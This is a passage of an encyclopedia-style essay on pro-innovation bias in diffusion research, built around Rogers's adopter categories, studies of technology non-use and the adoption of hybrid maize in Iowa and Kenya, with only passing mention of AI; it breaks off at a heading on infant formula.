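# Pro-innovation bias in technology adoption research and its effect on how AI caution and safety are framed

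## Diffusion research and the pro-innovation bias

Pro-innovation bias is the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation quickly and without altering it. An innovation is any idea, practice or object that is new to the people who might adopt it, such as a seed or a computer program. Everett Rogers, an American sociologist, described the bias in a 1971 book with F. Floyd Shoemaker. He had found it in his own field, diffusion research, which studies how innovations spread through a group of people or organisations over time.

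Pro-innovation bias leads researchers to assume that everyone should adopt an innovation. Under that assumption, a farmer or doctor who has not adopted it must be slow, badly informed or afraid of change, and nobody needs to ask whether there was a good reason. Similar judgements now come up about artificial intelligence (AI). Surveys sort people by whether they use the new tools, governments want more of their citizens to use them, and a few developers have built systems and then withheld them because they might cause harm. Decades earlier, researchers studying seeds, drugs and baby milk also faced the question of whether people who hold back are failing at something or judging well.

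### The adoption curve and its five categories

Diffusion research took shape in the 1940s, when two sociologists studied how Iowa farmers had adopted hybrid maize. Later researchers copied their method of surveying people after an innovation had spread and asking when each had adopted it. Rogers pulled the results together in a 1962 textbook, *Diffusion of Innovations*, and kept revising it. In the third edition, Rogers (1983) put the number of publications in the field at over 3,000.

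The most familiar result of diffusion research is the S-curve. The number of people who adopt an innovation each year usually follows a bell curve, so the cumulative total rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Rogers attributed this shape to communication between peers. Early on, there are few adopters to spread the word. Later there are many, but after the halfway mark each of them finds it harder to meet anyone who has not heard. He borrowed the reasoning from experiments on learning, in which the gain from each trial is proportional to what the learner already knows multiplied by what is left to learn. Substituting adopters for knowledge produces the S-curve, but it also tacitly treats every non-adopter as someone who has yet to adopt. Rogers thought that once adoption had passed 20 or 25%, it was probably impossible to stop.

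Early researchers called people who adopted innovations quickly "lighthouses" or "advance scouts" and those who adopted them slowly "drones", "parochials" or "diehards". Rogers replaced these names with five categories, which he defined by dividing the bell curve of adoption dates using its mean and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the dates spread around the mean).

| Category | Date of adoption | Share | Rogers's word for them |
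|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | More than two standard deviations before the mean | 2.5% | Venturesome |
| Early adopters | Between two and one standard deviations before the mean | 13.5% | Respectable |
| Early majority | Up to one standard deviation before the mean | 34% | Deliberate |
| Late majority | Up to one standard deviation after the mean | 34% | Skeptical |
| Laggards | More than one standard deviation after the mean | 16% | Traditional |

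The share of people in each adopter category comes from the geometry of the bell curve, not from research on people. The last 16% to adopt are laggards by definition, whether the whole village took twenty years or two weeks. A person who never adopts has no adoption date, so the calculation leaves that person out. Rogers conceded in a parenthesis that his categories were exhaustive "except for nonadopters". To get around this, he combined many innovations into one innovativeness score. That gives everyone a place, but a farmer loses points for turning down a useless product just as he would for turning down a useful one.

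Rogers wrote that most people look at the road ahead, while the laggard's attention "is fixed on the rear-view mirror". But he allowed that laggards' resistance might be entirely rational, since they had little money and could not afford a failure. He agreed that "laggard" was a bad name and attributed this to everyone else's pro-innovation bias, but he kept the word because he expected any replacement to sound just as bad before long.

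### Where the bias comes from

Rogers defined the bias in 1983 as the implication in most diffusion research that all members of a social system should adopt an innovation, that it should spread faster, and that nobody should reject it or re-invent it (change it to suit their own situation). Researchers seldom stated these assumptions, which Rogers thought made the bias more dangerous. As a result, they did little work on ignorance of innovations, rejection, or discontinuance (giving up an innovation after adopting it). They also neglected research on campaigns to stop harmful things, such as cigarettes, from spreading.

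He traced the bias partly to the Iowa study of hybrid maize. He believed the maize had been profitable for every farmer in the study, and that researchers carried the same expectations over to innovations with a much smaller advantage. He wrote of these innovations, "Many individuals, for their own good, should not adopt them."

Financial ties also contributed to the bias. Change agencies, the organisations that work to get an innovation adopted, paid for much of the research. They also hired the researchers as consultants and might later employ their students. These sponsors probably wanted research that would speed up diffusion, and according to the encyclopedia article *Agricultural Innovation*, rural sociologists and farm advisory researchers traditionally worked on ways to do that.

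The bias also has causes that do not depend on sponsors. A successful innovation leaves a record of who adopted it and when, which researchers can collect later, whereas people who rejected an innovation or quietly dropped it are hard to find. The choice of topic also contributes. Sometimes a sponsor chooses the innovation, as when a maker of home computers wants to know how to sell them faster. Researchers who choose for themselves tend to pick whatever is spreading quickly, because it looks more interesting and more relevant to policy. Rogers said that, as a result, the field knew far more about adoption than about rejection, and more about continued use than about discontinuance.

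Rogers was describing his own field, and he gave no count of how many studies had the bias, so his account does not measure how common it was. He claimed that very little had changed since 1971, and the fifth edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) still had a section on the bias.

Everett Rogers proposed five remedies for the pro-innovation bias. First, researchers should study an innovation while it is still spreading, at two or more dates, so that they see failures as well as successes. When he tried this himself, the change agency used his first results to improve its campaign, so on his return he was partly studying the effects of his own study. Second, researchers should choose innovations more carefully and compare an unsuccessful one with a successful one. Third, they should accept that rejection, discontinuance and re-invention are common and may be reasonable from the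 person's point of view. Fourth, they should look at the wider setting, including who decided that the innovation ought to spread. Fifth, they should ask people why they adopt, which hardly anyone had done. The answers can be awkward for a sponsor. Lawrence Mohr, who studied health organisations in the 1960s, concluded that the large and successful ones took up most new programmes for prestige, once they had solved their immediate problems.

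Rogers chose the seat belt as his example of an innovation that had failed to spread. Only about 20 to 25% of Americans used seat belts at the time, and few people would now defend that as a sound rejection. So a researcher can take non-adoption seriously without approving of it, though Rogers could have been clearer about this. He wrote that a decision to adopt or reject "is always right in the eyes of the individual" at the moment of making it. This is sensible advice for an interviewer, but as a verdict on the decision it would make every rejection correct, including that of the seat belt, and leave no way to tell a good judgement from a mistake.

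He called the opposite error overadoption, which happens when people adopt something that experts think they should reject. His example was the CAT scanner, a machine that builds an image of the body from X-rays taken at many angles. The United States had 6 of them in 1973 and 1,471 in 1980. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that they had spread without formal proof of their safety and efficacy. The machines clustered in wealthy districts, and a 1981 conference found that some hospitals in major cities still had none. A curve of total purchases cannot show that some places had too many scanners while others had too few.

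### Individual-blame

Diffusion researchers also tended to side with the promoters of an innovation against its intended audience. Rogers connected this with individual-blame, the habit of attributing people's problems to their own faults. He compared it to the view that "if the shoe doesn't fit, there's something wrong with your foot". System-blame attributes the problems to the innovation, the organisations that promote it or the circumstances in which people live.

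One of his illustrations comes from a job training scheme in Chicago for black men from the inner city. The trainers stressed punctuality but had little success. The scheme called in two social psychologists, Caplan and Nelson, who found that only a quarter of the trainees owned an alarm clock or wristwatch and that the men had to rely on poor public transport to reach jobs in the suburbs. They recommended handing out alarm clocks. Although the scheme could spend thousands on training, its managers rejected the clocks as inappropriate and unrealistic.

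Diffusion researchers showed the same habit in what they measured. To predict who would adopt early, they recorded education, income, farm size and exposure to newspapers and radio. They rarely considered that the promoters might have given poor information or recommended something unsuitable. A closer look sometimes showed that the innovation suited later adopters less well because they had smaller farms and less money. Rogers thought such people might have been extremely rational in not adopting.

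Individual-blame bias can also be self-fulfilling. Change agents, the field staff of a change agency, come to believe that late adopters are traditional and will not listen, so they stop visiting them. The late adopters then get less information and help, which makes them less likely to adopt and appears to confirm the agents' belief.

Rogers's own data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. In a 1966 survey of 1,207 Brazilian farmers, contact with change agents and farm size both rose steadily from laggards to innovators. Neglect by change agents may have made the laggards late, but agents may also have preferred big farms, or laggards may have avoided agents. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, and most studies in the field were single surveys. In a 1968 tabulation, about 88% of 1,084 empirical publications rested on one round of questions.

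He wanted researchers to keep using individual explanations but stop treating them as complete. More usefully, he distinguished the cause of an event, which is established with evidence, from blame, which depends on values and opinion. Diffusion researchers had sometimes taken their sponsors' view of who was to blame and reported it as a finding about causes.

### Later critics and the study of non-use

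Sponsors cannot be the whole explanation, since many people with nothing to sell share the bias. Downs and Mohr (1976), trying to explain in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Innovation* why findings about innovation in organisations varied from study to study, observed in passing that "the act of innovating is still heavily laden with positive value". People want an organisation to be innovative much as they want it to be efficient, but by then progress and growth had lost that automatic approval.

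Research on people who do not use a technology developed largely around the internet. In the 1990s most forecasters assumed that anyone who tried the internet would keep using it. *They came, they surfed, they went back to the beach* (Wyatt, 2000) cites an American telephone survey that contradicted this assumption. In October 1995 about 8% of respondents used the internet and another 8% had stopped using it. A year later the figures were 19% and 11%. The surveyors, James Katz and Philip Aspden, had included "former user" as a category only for logical completeness, so they found by chance a group that most researchers had not thought to look for.

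Wyatt sorted non-users by whether they had ever used the technology and whether they had a choice. Some had never wanted it, and others had never had access to it. Among those who stopped, some were bored or had found alternatives, while others lost their access or could no longer afford it. She warned researchers against treating use as the norm and non-use as "a deficiency to be remedied". She also wondered whether the internet might boom and then collapse, as CB radio had. It did not collapse, and forecasters were right that the total number of users would grow. But we can learn little from that growth about why any particular person left, or whether that person was wrong to.

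In 2009 Satchell and Dourish, in *Beyond The User*, brought the argument to the study of human-computer interaction. The adoption curve, they pointed out, has room only for people who do not use a technology *yet*. They described six forms of non-use:

- lagging adoption, where people are simply later than others;
- active resistance, where they refuse for reasons such as privacy or control over their time;
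- disenchantment, a reluctant or partial use that goes with regret for an older way of doing things;
- disenfranchisement, where poverty, disability or geography shuts them out;
- displacement, where someone else operates the technology for them, as when the owner of a village's only telephone relays messages;
- disinterest.

Of the forms of non-use that Satchell and Dourish list, only lagging adoption fits on Rogers's curve. They offered the list as provisional and drew their examples from studies with other purposes, so it shows the variety of non-use but not how common each form is.

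Refusal, or deliberate non-adoption on stated grounds, gets much attention in this literature. In *Why study technology non-use?* (2015), Baumer, Ames and colleagues noted ample cases of people who want a technology and cannot have it, and also described people who would like to stop using one and do not. Sweidan and Ejercito, in *Non-user* (2022), add those who lose access because a company or a state withdraws it. Whether someone uses a technology is therefore not a reliable sign of what they want.

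Asking people why they don't use a technology only partly shows whether they chose not to. *(Re)Examining the Non-Use of ICT* (Kellner, Massou and Morelli, 2010) discusses a 2009 American survey of 2,253 people, in which 21% said they did not use the internet. Half of these non-users gave lack of interest as their main reason, but 48% of non-users had incomes under $20,000 a year, and 77% had no education beyond high school. Another study in the same review attributed non-use mainly to people not knowing what the internet could do for them. Someone who reports no interest may have considered the internet and decided against it, or may never have had the chance to find out what it offers.

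Historians and sociologists meanwhile began to study the idea of innovation itself. *Bringing Fences Down* (Brandão and Bagattolli, 2023) traces this work to a 2010 workshop in Helsinki and to the historian Benoît Godin, who showed that "innovation" was for centuries a term of abuse for heresy and social upheaval, and became praise only in the twentieth century. The best-known collection is *Critical Studies of Innovation* (2017), whose editors, Godin and Vinck, argue that the competing theories of innovation share a bias, dismissing resistance as irrational and overlooking the value of non-users. Barbara Bok, who reviewed the book, describes chapters on companies that choose to slow down or not to innovate, and on the withdrawal of products such as pesticides once people recognise the risks. She liked the book but thought the critics gave too little attention to their own blind spots, since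 they too emphasise some things and leave others out. Brandão and Bagattolli deny that the movement campaigns against innovation.

### Five questions to put to a study

J. D. Eveland, whom Rogers quoted with approval, defended the researchers in 1979. He wrote that there was "nothing inherently wrong" with valuing innovation. Many innovations are good by almost any standard, and helping them to spread is close to a public duty. This seems right. A researcher who studies seat belts need not pretend to have no view on whether they save lives. But Eveland and Rogers agreed that the researcher still has to find out how an innovation looks to the people who might adopt it. A belief that an innovation is good becomes a bias when it replaces that inquiry.

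So an enthusiastic study may be sound, and a sceptical one may be careless. Five questions help to tell which is which:

1. *Who paid for the study, and who chose the innovation?* A sponsor with something to sell may be right about it. The answer is a reason to check the findings, and no reason to throw them out.
2. *Can its categories show that someone should not adopt?* Rogers's five cannot, because every place in them is a date of adoption.
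3. *Did the researchers ask for reasons, or assume them?* Where they did ask, the answers need setting against income, schooling and access, as the American internet survey shows.
4. *Do they blame the person or the system?* One sign is whether they measured anything about the promoters, such as how often they visited, what they charged and how good their information was.
5. *Do they count harms and discontinuance?* Harm can fall on people who adopt, and it can fall on people who wait. The cost of delay is the harm that an innovation would have prevented had people adopted it sooner. With seat belts it was paid in road deaths. With the CAT scanner the worry ran the other way as well, to small children and repeated doses of radiation.

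## Hybrid maize in Iowa and Kenya

Rogers traced the pro-innovation bias partly to a study of how Iowa farmers took up hybrid maize. Until the 1930s most American farmers let the wind pollinate their maize and saved kernels from the best ears to plant the next spring. Early in the twentieth century, breeders found that crossing two lines of maize, each inbred for several generations, could produce offspring that outyielded ordinary maize. But the inbred parents produced too little seed for anyone to sell it at a reasonable price. In 1918 Donald F. Jones, of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, solved this problem by crossing two hybrids with each other. Kernels saved from a hybrid field yield much less the next year, so farmers who adopt hybrid maize have to buy seed every spring.

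### Ryan and Gross's survey

The Iowa Agricultural Experiment Station had a stake in hybrid seed. It ran yield trials and in 1933 began supplying farmers with its own hybrids. Bryce Ryan, a sociologist, came to what is now Iowa State University in 1938. Administrators there worried that farmers were adopting the seed too slowly, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Bryce Ryan and Neal C. Gross* (2016). The Station funded Ryan's study in 1942, and Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change* gives the purpose as helping later farm innovations spread. In Rogers's terms, a change agency commissioned the research. This does not make the findings wrong, but it helps explain why the researchers examined what made some farmers adopt faster than others and assumed that faster was better.

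Ryan's assistant, Neal Gross, interviewed about 300 farmers around two small towns, Scranton and Grand Junction. Ryan and Gross analysed the answers of 259 of them in *The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities* (1943). Gross asked each farmer when he had first heard of hybrid seed, when he had first planted it, how much of his land he had planted with it each year and who had persuaded him. He also recorded details such as the farmer's age and schooling. The farmers were recalling events up to thirteen years old, so the dates are approximate.

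All but two of the 259 farmers adopted hybrid seed between 1928 and 1941. About 10% had done so by 1933 and 40% by 1936, and most of the rest followed within a few years, so the number of new adopters each year roughly followed a bell curve. Farmers had usually heard of the seed from salesmen, but it was mostly their neighbours who persuaded them to plant it. Almost every farmer switched gradually, typically trying the seed on a small part of his land and expanding over several seasons.

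The two sociologists judged late adopters harshly in a longer bulletin published in 1950, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*. They called the spread of hybrid maize an "epic" of scientific agriculture and treated the study of delay as a study of "technological conservatism". They described early adopters as flexible, calculating and "urbanized", and late ones as bound by tradition. They wrote that farmers who had refused even to try the seed until after 1937 or 1938 were "conservative beyond all demands of reasonable business methods". They also suggested that policies meant to preserve traditional rural communities might hinder technical progress. They could say this only because they believed that hybrid maize had been profitable since the early 1930s.

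*The Diffusion Paradigm* traces the basic design of diffusion research to the survey. George Beal and Joe Bohlen, two Iowa State sociologists who summarised the research for farm advisers, took hybrid seed as their teaching example. In *The Diffusion Process* (1957), they divided a farmer's decision into awareness, interest, evaluation, trial and adoption, with no stage for rejection. According to Valente and Rogers's history of the field, the approach spread among rural sociologists in the American Midwest in the 1950s and 1960s and then to other disciplines. Rural sociologists had lost interest by the late 1960s, partly because American farms were producing too much and few people wanted to pay for research on how to produce more.

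Hybrid maize was an unusual innovation to generalise from because nearly everyone in the two communities adopted it. Ryan and Gross could compare early adopters with late ones, but only two men in their study had rejected it. Later researchers asked the same questions about innovations that suited only some people.

### Griliches's curve and its ceiling

Zvi Griliches, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied the same seed across the country and reached a much kinder view of the people who did not plant it. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, used the Department of Agriculture's yearly estimates of the share of maize land planted with hybrids in 31 states, and in 132 smaller districts within them. To each set of figures he fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve with this formula:

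P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

- *P* is the percentage of maize land planted with hybrid seed in a given year.
- *t* is the year, counted from 1940, so 1936 is −4.
- *K* is the ceiling, the percentage at which the curve levels off.
- *b* is the slope, which sets how fast planting rises from near zero to near the ceiling.
- *a* moves the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape.
- *e* is the constant 2.718, the base of natural logarithms.

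Long before the seed arrives, the term with *e* is very large and *P* is close to zero. Over the years that term shrinks towards zero and *P* approaches *K*. The yearly growth in *P* is bP(1 − P/K), which is largest when planting has reached half the ceiling. Rogers's reasoning also produces an S-curve, but he counted everyone who had not adopted as a future adopter. In Griliches's formula, growth depends on the distance left to *K*, which can be well below 100%.

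To estimate the terms, Griliches rearranged the formula into the equation of a straight line, ln(P/(K − P)) = a + bt. He plotted the data on special graph paper, tried different values of *K* until the points lay roughly straight, and then calculated *a* and *b* by least squares, the usual way to fit a line. For Iowa, *K* is 100%, *b* is 1.02 and *a* works out at about 2.2. The formula then gives 5% for 1935 and 90% for 1940, compared with recorded figures of 6% and 90%.

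Griliches took the year in which an area reached 10% of its ceiling as the date when good seed came on sale there. Five of his states show how much the three numbers varied:

| State | Year it reached 10% of its ceiling | Slope (b) | Ceiling (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 65% |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 0.59 | 90% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% |
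| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% |

Planting rises from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in four years with a slope of 1, and in eight years with a slope of 0.5.

The starting dates depended mostly on seed suppliers. A hybrid bred for Iowa does badly in Georgia, where the growing season and pests are different, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region. Griliches called hybrid maize the "invention of a method of inventing". Seed companies went first to places with a lot of maize land, where they expected the most profit. In the Corn Belt, the main maize region of the Midwest, salesmen visited individual farms, but in the South, where fields were small and scattered, farmers had to go to a shop. The southern experiment stations produced little of use until the mid-1940s. Griliches concluded that it made no sense to blame southern farmers for being slow before anyone had offered them a suitable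 seed.

Adoption ceilings depended on whether the seed was profitable. Hybrids raised yields by roughly the same percentage everywhere, and the seed's price varied little, so the extra maize easily covered the cost of the seed on good land but might not on poor land. Griliches wrote that for some farmers the switch was "actually not worth the cost". Other farmers grew maize only to feed their families, a cow and a few chickens, and had nobody to sell a surplus to. A higher yield would have helped them only if they had another use for the land it freed, and many already had idle land. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) reported that hybrid planting in the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota had levelled off at 30 to 60%, and that hybrids were profitable there only on the better or irrigated land.

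The ceiling *K* improves on the five adopter categories because the model has a place for a farmer who never plants hybrids. But Griliches did not check whether the particular farmers who never planted them were right. He read *K* off the adoption curve and then showed that it tended to be higher where farms had more maize land and better yields. Those two measures accounted for 71% of the variation in *K* between states (on a transformed scale). Adding a third measure, for the farm's capital, still accounted for only 39% between districts. *K* is also a share of land, so a ceiling of 65% could mean that about a third of farmers refused the seed or that all of them used it only on their better fields.

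Griliches warned that the ceilings on adoption would change if breeders produced better hybrids, and by 1960 he expected the South to level off at 70 to 80%, well above his earlier estimates for Louisiana (53%) and South Carolina (60%). Nationally, hybrids covered 96% of maize land by 1960, according to *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption* (Sutch 2011). A farmer who was right to refuse the hybrids available in 1945 could therefore have been wrong to refuse the better ones available in 1960.

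### The dispute with the sociologists

Griliches thought that profit explained most of what the sociologists had attributed to character. When he added an index of farmers' living standards to his calculations of how fast states adopted hybrid maize, it made no significant difference. He accepted that personality and education might help predict who would adopt first or last, but expected such differences to cancel out between regions. He said that with a little ingenuity he could redefine 90% of the sociological variables as economic ones.

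Poor people and poor maize land went together in most of the United States, so a regional comparison could hardly separate slow adoption by poor farmers from slow adoption on poor land. Griliches found an exception on the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not especially poor yet adopted slowly, and he attributed this to the land. The argument continued in the journal *Rural Sociology*, where Eugene Havens and Rogers maintained in 1961 that farmers' contact with one another explained the speed of adoption better than profit did. Griliches replied that this was a false choice. He had a point, because neighbours can tell each other whether a seed is profitable.

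His own position also had a weakness. He predicted that wherever farmers seemed to be ignoring a profit, a closer look would show that "the change was not as profitable as it appeared to be". This is an excellent reason to investigate, but assuming it is true reverses the pro-innovation bias, because it treats every refusal as evidence that the innovation was unprofitable and rules out the possibility that a farmer was mistaken to refuse.

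### Did the seed pay every farmer in Iowa?

Rogers believed that hybrid maize had been profitable for every farmer in the Iowa study. Ryan and Gross assumed this was true in the early 1930s, and Griliches in effect did too by using a yield advantage of 15 to 20%. None of the sources Griliches cited for that figure covered the first half of the 1930s. Similarly, in *H. A. Wallace and the Development of Hybrid Corn*, Brown thought the advantage was so great that hybrids would in time have won over "even the most conservative farmers". Brown had been president of Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest hybrid seed company.

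Sutch went back to the Iowa yield trials, in which a volunteer farmer in each of twelve districts planted hybrids and ordinary varieties side by side. From 1926 to 1933 hybrids yielded more than ordinary maize almost every time, by 9.3% on average. In the district where Iowans first adopted hybrids widely, the advantage was only 7%.

Sutch then calculated what the 9.3% yield gain was worth during the Depression. Hybrid seed cost about $6 a bushel, and a bushel planted three acres, so the seed cost about $2 an acre. Maize sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so a farmer needed more than six extra bushels an acre to get the money back. The average Iowa farm yielded 38.2 bushels an acre, so it would have gained 3.6 bushels, worth $1.14, and lost money on the seed. The experienced farmers who ran the trials got 61.3 bushels with ordinary seed and could expect 5.7 more from hybrids, worth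 $1.82, so they would have lost money too.

Whether adoption was profitable depended on prices. In the late 1920s maize fetched at least 80 cents a bushel, and for the 1930 planting Pioneer charged $10.43 a bushel for seed, or $3.48 an acre. At those prices the trial farmers would have gained about $1.08 an acre by adopting, and the average farmer would have lost 64 cents. So for a time the same seed at the same price may have been profitable for the better farmers but not for their neighbours.

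Sutch's calculation averages all the hybrids in the trials, but a well-informed farmer would have bought one of the better ones. It also leaves out that hybrid plants stood up better and resisted disease, advantages that Griliches mentioned but could not measure. It omits some drawbacks as well. A farmer who bought hybrid seed had to deal with a salesman every year and gave up selecting his own seed, a skill in which many took pride.

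Sutch gives two reasons why some farmers adopted hybrid maize before 1936. The first is the seed companies' terms. Pioneer's salesmen would give a reluctant farmer enough free seed for half his land, and in return take half of the *extra* crop it produced. They usually offered this to one farmer on each lane, hoping that the neighbours would notice. Some other farmers got a guaranteed yield. These offers moved the risk from the farmer to the company, so a sensible farmer could accept one even if he doubted the seed.

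The second reason concerns Henry A. Wallace, who founded Pioneer in 1926 and had a plain conflict of interest because he kept a financial stake in the company after becoming US Secretary of Agriculture in 1933. *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption* (Sutch 2008) attributes early adoption mainly to "a sustained propaganda campaign" by Wallace's department. The department's 1936 yearbook, which members of Congress distributed widely to farmers, advertised yield gains of up to 35%. But it came out after the first adopters had decided, so it cannot explain much of the adoption before 1936. The companies' free seed is a better explanation.

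In 1936 a severe drought hit the western Corn Belt. In many parts of Iowa, according to the head of another seed company, hybrids yielded about twice as much as the other maize on the same farm. The share of Iowa's maize land planted with hybrids rose by 21 percentage points in 1937. Pioneer sold 40,586 bushels of seed for that year's crop, up from 16,525 in 1933, even though the price had risen to $9.96. The companies put the profits into research, and the next generation of hybrids was clearly better in ordinary years too.

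Sutch tested this account on 44 districts. Those that lost more of their 1936 crop reached 40% hybrid planting earlier, but the effect was modest. He estimated that a district that lost 40% of its crop reached that level about seven months sooner than one that lost nothing, while a district whose normal yield was ten bushels an acre higher reached it about two and a half years sooner. The second result fits Griliches's argument that farmers adopt faster where they have more to gain. The drought explanation also may not apply outside Iowa. Meyers and Rhode (2020), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, found that hybrids in Iowa tolerated heat better than ordinary maize between 1928 and 1942, but did not find this in other states.

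Rogers's statement holds for the end of the period and probably fails for the beginning. An Iowa farmer who kept his own seed in 1932 was very likely right. The men Ryan and Gross criticised most sharply, who had not tried a single field by 1938, are harder to defend. By then they had seen the drought, the seed was improving, and a three-acre trial cost about $10. Sutch's calculations cover the early 1930s, so they do not justify these men's delay. But they mean that Ryan and Gross had no basis for treating late adoption as a sign of character, because a farmer's adoption date alone does not show what the seed would have earned on his farm that year.

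### The blight of 1970

Hybrid maize had one large drawback that no survey in the 1940s could have found. To make hybrid seed, workers had to pull the pollen-bearing tassels off one of the parent plants so that it could not fertilise itself. In the 1950s seed companies began to avoid this work by using a strain from Texas whose plants produced no working pollen. The trait came from the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, which plants inherit only from the mother. By 1970 roughly 85% of American maize, across seed brands, carried the Texas cytoplasm.

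A new form of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight was especially damaging to plants with this cytoplasm. In 1970 it destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop, a loss of around a billion dollars. Researchers in the Philippines had reported in the early 1960s that maize of this type was unusually prone to the disease. After 1970 the seed companies went back to removing tassels. In 1972 the US National Academy of Sciences warned in *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* that other American crops were dangerously uniform too.

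The blight counts against the idea that an innovation should spread to everyone unaltered. Each farmer's choice of seed was reasonable on his own land, but because nearly all of them had bought seed with the same weakness, one disease could damage the whole country's crop. Farmers who had planted something different would have been a form of insurance, and a study that measures success by the adoption rate does not count that benefit. The blight does not show that the Iowa farmers who held out in the 1930s were right, since none of them was thinking of a fungus that appeared decades later, and the fault lay in one way of producing hybrid seed, not in hybrids as such.

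### Suri's Kenyan farmers

Hybrid maize spread much less completely in Kenya. Breeders released the first hybrids there in the 1960s, and four decades later many farmers still did not plant them, although hybrid plots produced far more maize on average. The usual explanations were that these farmers lacked information or credit, or were slow to learn. In *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (*Econometrica*, 2011), the economist Tavneet Suri proposed that both the gain from hybrid seed and the cost of getting it differed greatly from farm to farm.

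Suri used surveys of the same 1,200 or so households, conducted several times between 1997 and 2004 in most of Kenya's maize-growing areas. In each survey, 60 to 70% of the households planted hybrids, but about 30% switched into or out of hybrids from one survey to another. This switching is hard to explain with an S-curve of people gradually learning about a good technology, because the farmers who stopped had already tried the seed, and many of them later planted it again.

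Leaving out details such as rainfall, her model of a farmer's yield is:

y = δ + θ + (β + φθ)h

Here *y* is the logarithm of the farmer's maize yield per acre, and *δ* is a baseline common to all farmers that year. *θ* is how much more or less productive than average the farmer's land and skill are, which the researcher cannot observe directly. *h* is 1 if the farmer planted hybrid seed and 0 if not. The part in brackets is the gain from hybrids. *β* is the average gain, and *φ* is positive if more productive farmers gain more than others and negative if they gain less. An ordinary study estimates one average gain for everyone, which in effect assumes that *φ* is zero.

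A farmer's *θ* is hidden, but their planting history gives clues to it. Over two surveys, a household could have planted hybrids both times, neither time, only the first time or only the second. Suri compared yields across these four histories and estimated the values of *β* and *φ* that fitted them best. She found that *φ* was negative, so farmers who did well with ordinary seed gained less from hybrids than farmers who did badly with it.

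Her results divide the farmers into three groups. Those who planted hybrids every time had a moderate gain. Those who kept switching gained almost nothing, so a small change in the price of seed or in the family's cash could understandably change their decision. The largest estimated gains, around 150%, were for a small group who never planted hybrids. These estimates leave out the cost of getting the seed, and this group tended to live far from anyone who sold seed and fertiliser. Once she accounted for that cost, their decision also looked rational.

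A campaign to persuade farmers would not help the switchers, who already know the seed, and would do little for the remote group, whose problem is road access. Earlier diffusion researchers would have called both groups late adopters or laggards.

Suri's most striking result is also her least secure, because the households with the largest estimated gains never planted hybrids. She inferred their gains from their yields with ordinary seed, using a relationship estimated from all the households together. If that relationship does not hold for remote farms, the 150% estimate does not hold either. Valentin Verdier showed in 2020 that researchers can use surveys of this kind to estimate the average effect for people who change their behaviour, but must add assumptions to estimate it for people who never change.

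Measuring yields can mislead too. In *Money Matters* (2019), Jeffrey Michler, Emilia Tjernström and colleagues applied the same type of model to improved chickpeas in Ethiopia. The new chickpeas did not raise yields, but farmers had adopted them widely because they were more profitable. Differences in what farmers were good at growing played no significant part in adoption.

Some non-adoption may be a mistake by the farmer's own standards. Esther Duflo, Michael Kremer and Jonathan Robinson studied maize farmers in western Kenya and their use of fertiliser, which farmers often use with hybrid seed. *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* (2011) reported that many farmers failed to make an apparently profitable purchase, but did make it when offered free delivery for a short time just after harvest, while they still had money. The paper attributes this to procrastination. If that is right, a small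 change in timing can prevent some of these mistakes.

In Uganda the problem was the product. For *Lemon Technologies and Adoption* (2017), Tessa Bold and colleagues bought seed from local shops and estimated that less than half of it was genuine hybrid seed. They also found that the fertiliser lacked about 30% of its nutrients. A farmer who tried these products and gave them up had correctly judged what was for sale, even if hybrid seed does well in a trial plot.

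### Ten invented farmers

An adoption rate can hide differences in farmers' returns. In an invented example, ten farmers each have one acre. Extra maize sells for $10 a bag, and hybrid seed and the fertiliser it needs cost each farmer $30. Eight farmers live near a shop and spend $5 getting there. Farmers I and J live in the hills and lose many days' work to the journey, which costs them $80 and $75 respectively.

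| Farmer | Extra bags from hybrid seed | Value | Total cost | Net gain | Plants it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | $80 | $35 | +$45 | Yes |
| B | 7 | $70 | $35 | +$35 | Yes |
| C | 6 | $60 | $35 | +$25 | Yes |
| D | 5 | $50 | $35 | +$15 | Yes |
| E | 4 | $40 | $35 | +$5 | Yes |
| F | 3 | $30 | $35 | −$5 | Yes |
| G | 2 | $20 | $35 | −$15 | No |
| H | 1 | $10 | $35 | −$25 | No |
| I | 10 | $100 | $110 | −$10 | No |
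| J | 9 | $90 | $105 | −$15 | No |

Six of the ten farmers plant hybrid seed, so a survey would report 60% adoption. The average gain is 5.5 bags, worth $55. Seed and fertiliser cost $30, and a trip to the shop normally costs $5. Hybrid seed is profitable on those averages, so a ministry might reasonably conclude that the other four farmers need persuading.

The four farmers who have not adopted, G, H, I and J, are right to refuse at present costs. If a campaign persuaded them to adopt, the adoption rate would rise to 100% and together they would lose $65 a season. The only farmer making a mistake is F, who adopted, perhaps because a neighbour's field looked good. The seed does little on G and H's land. I and J would gain more from it than anyone else, but their travel cost is too high. If a trader opened a shop in the hills and cut that cost to $5, they would make $65 and $55, and would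 then be wrong not to plant it.

With that shop open, the right number of adopters is seven, made up of farmers A to E and the two in the hills. If instead only farmer I takes up the seed and farmer F gives it up, the village is $70 a season better off, but the adoption rate in the survey is still 60%.

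## Infant formula in poor countries

Rogers used infant formula, a powdered substitute for breast milk that parents mix with water and feed from a bottle, as an extreme example of the pro-innovation bias. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, he presented it as one of the few innovations that had spread widely with disastrous results for most adopters. By comparison, planting hybrid maize too early cost an average Iowa farmer less than a dollar an acre.

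### How formula spread

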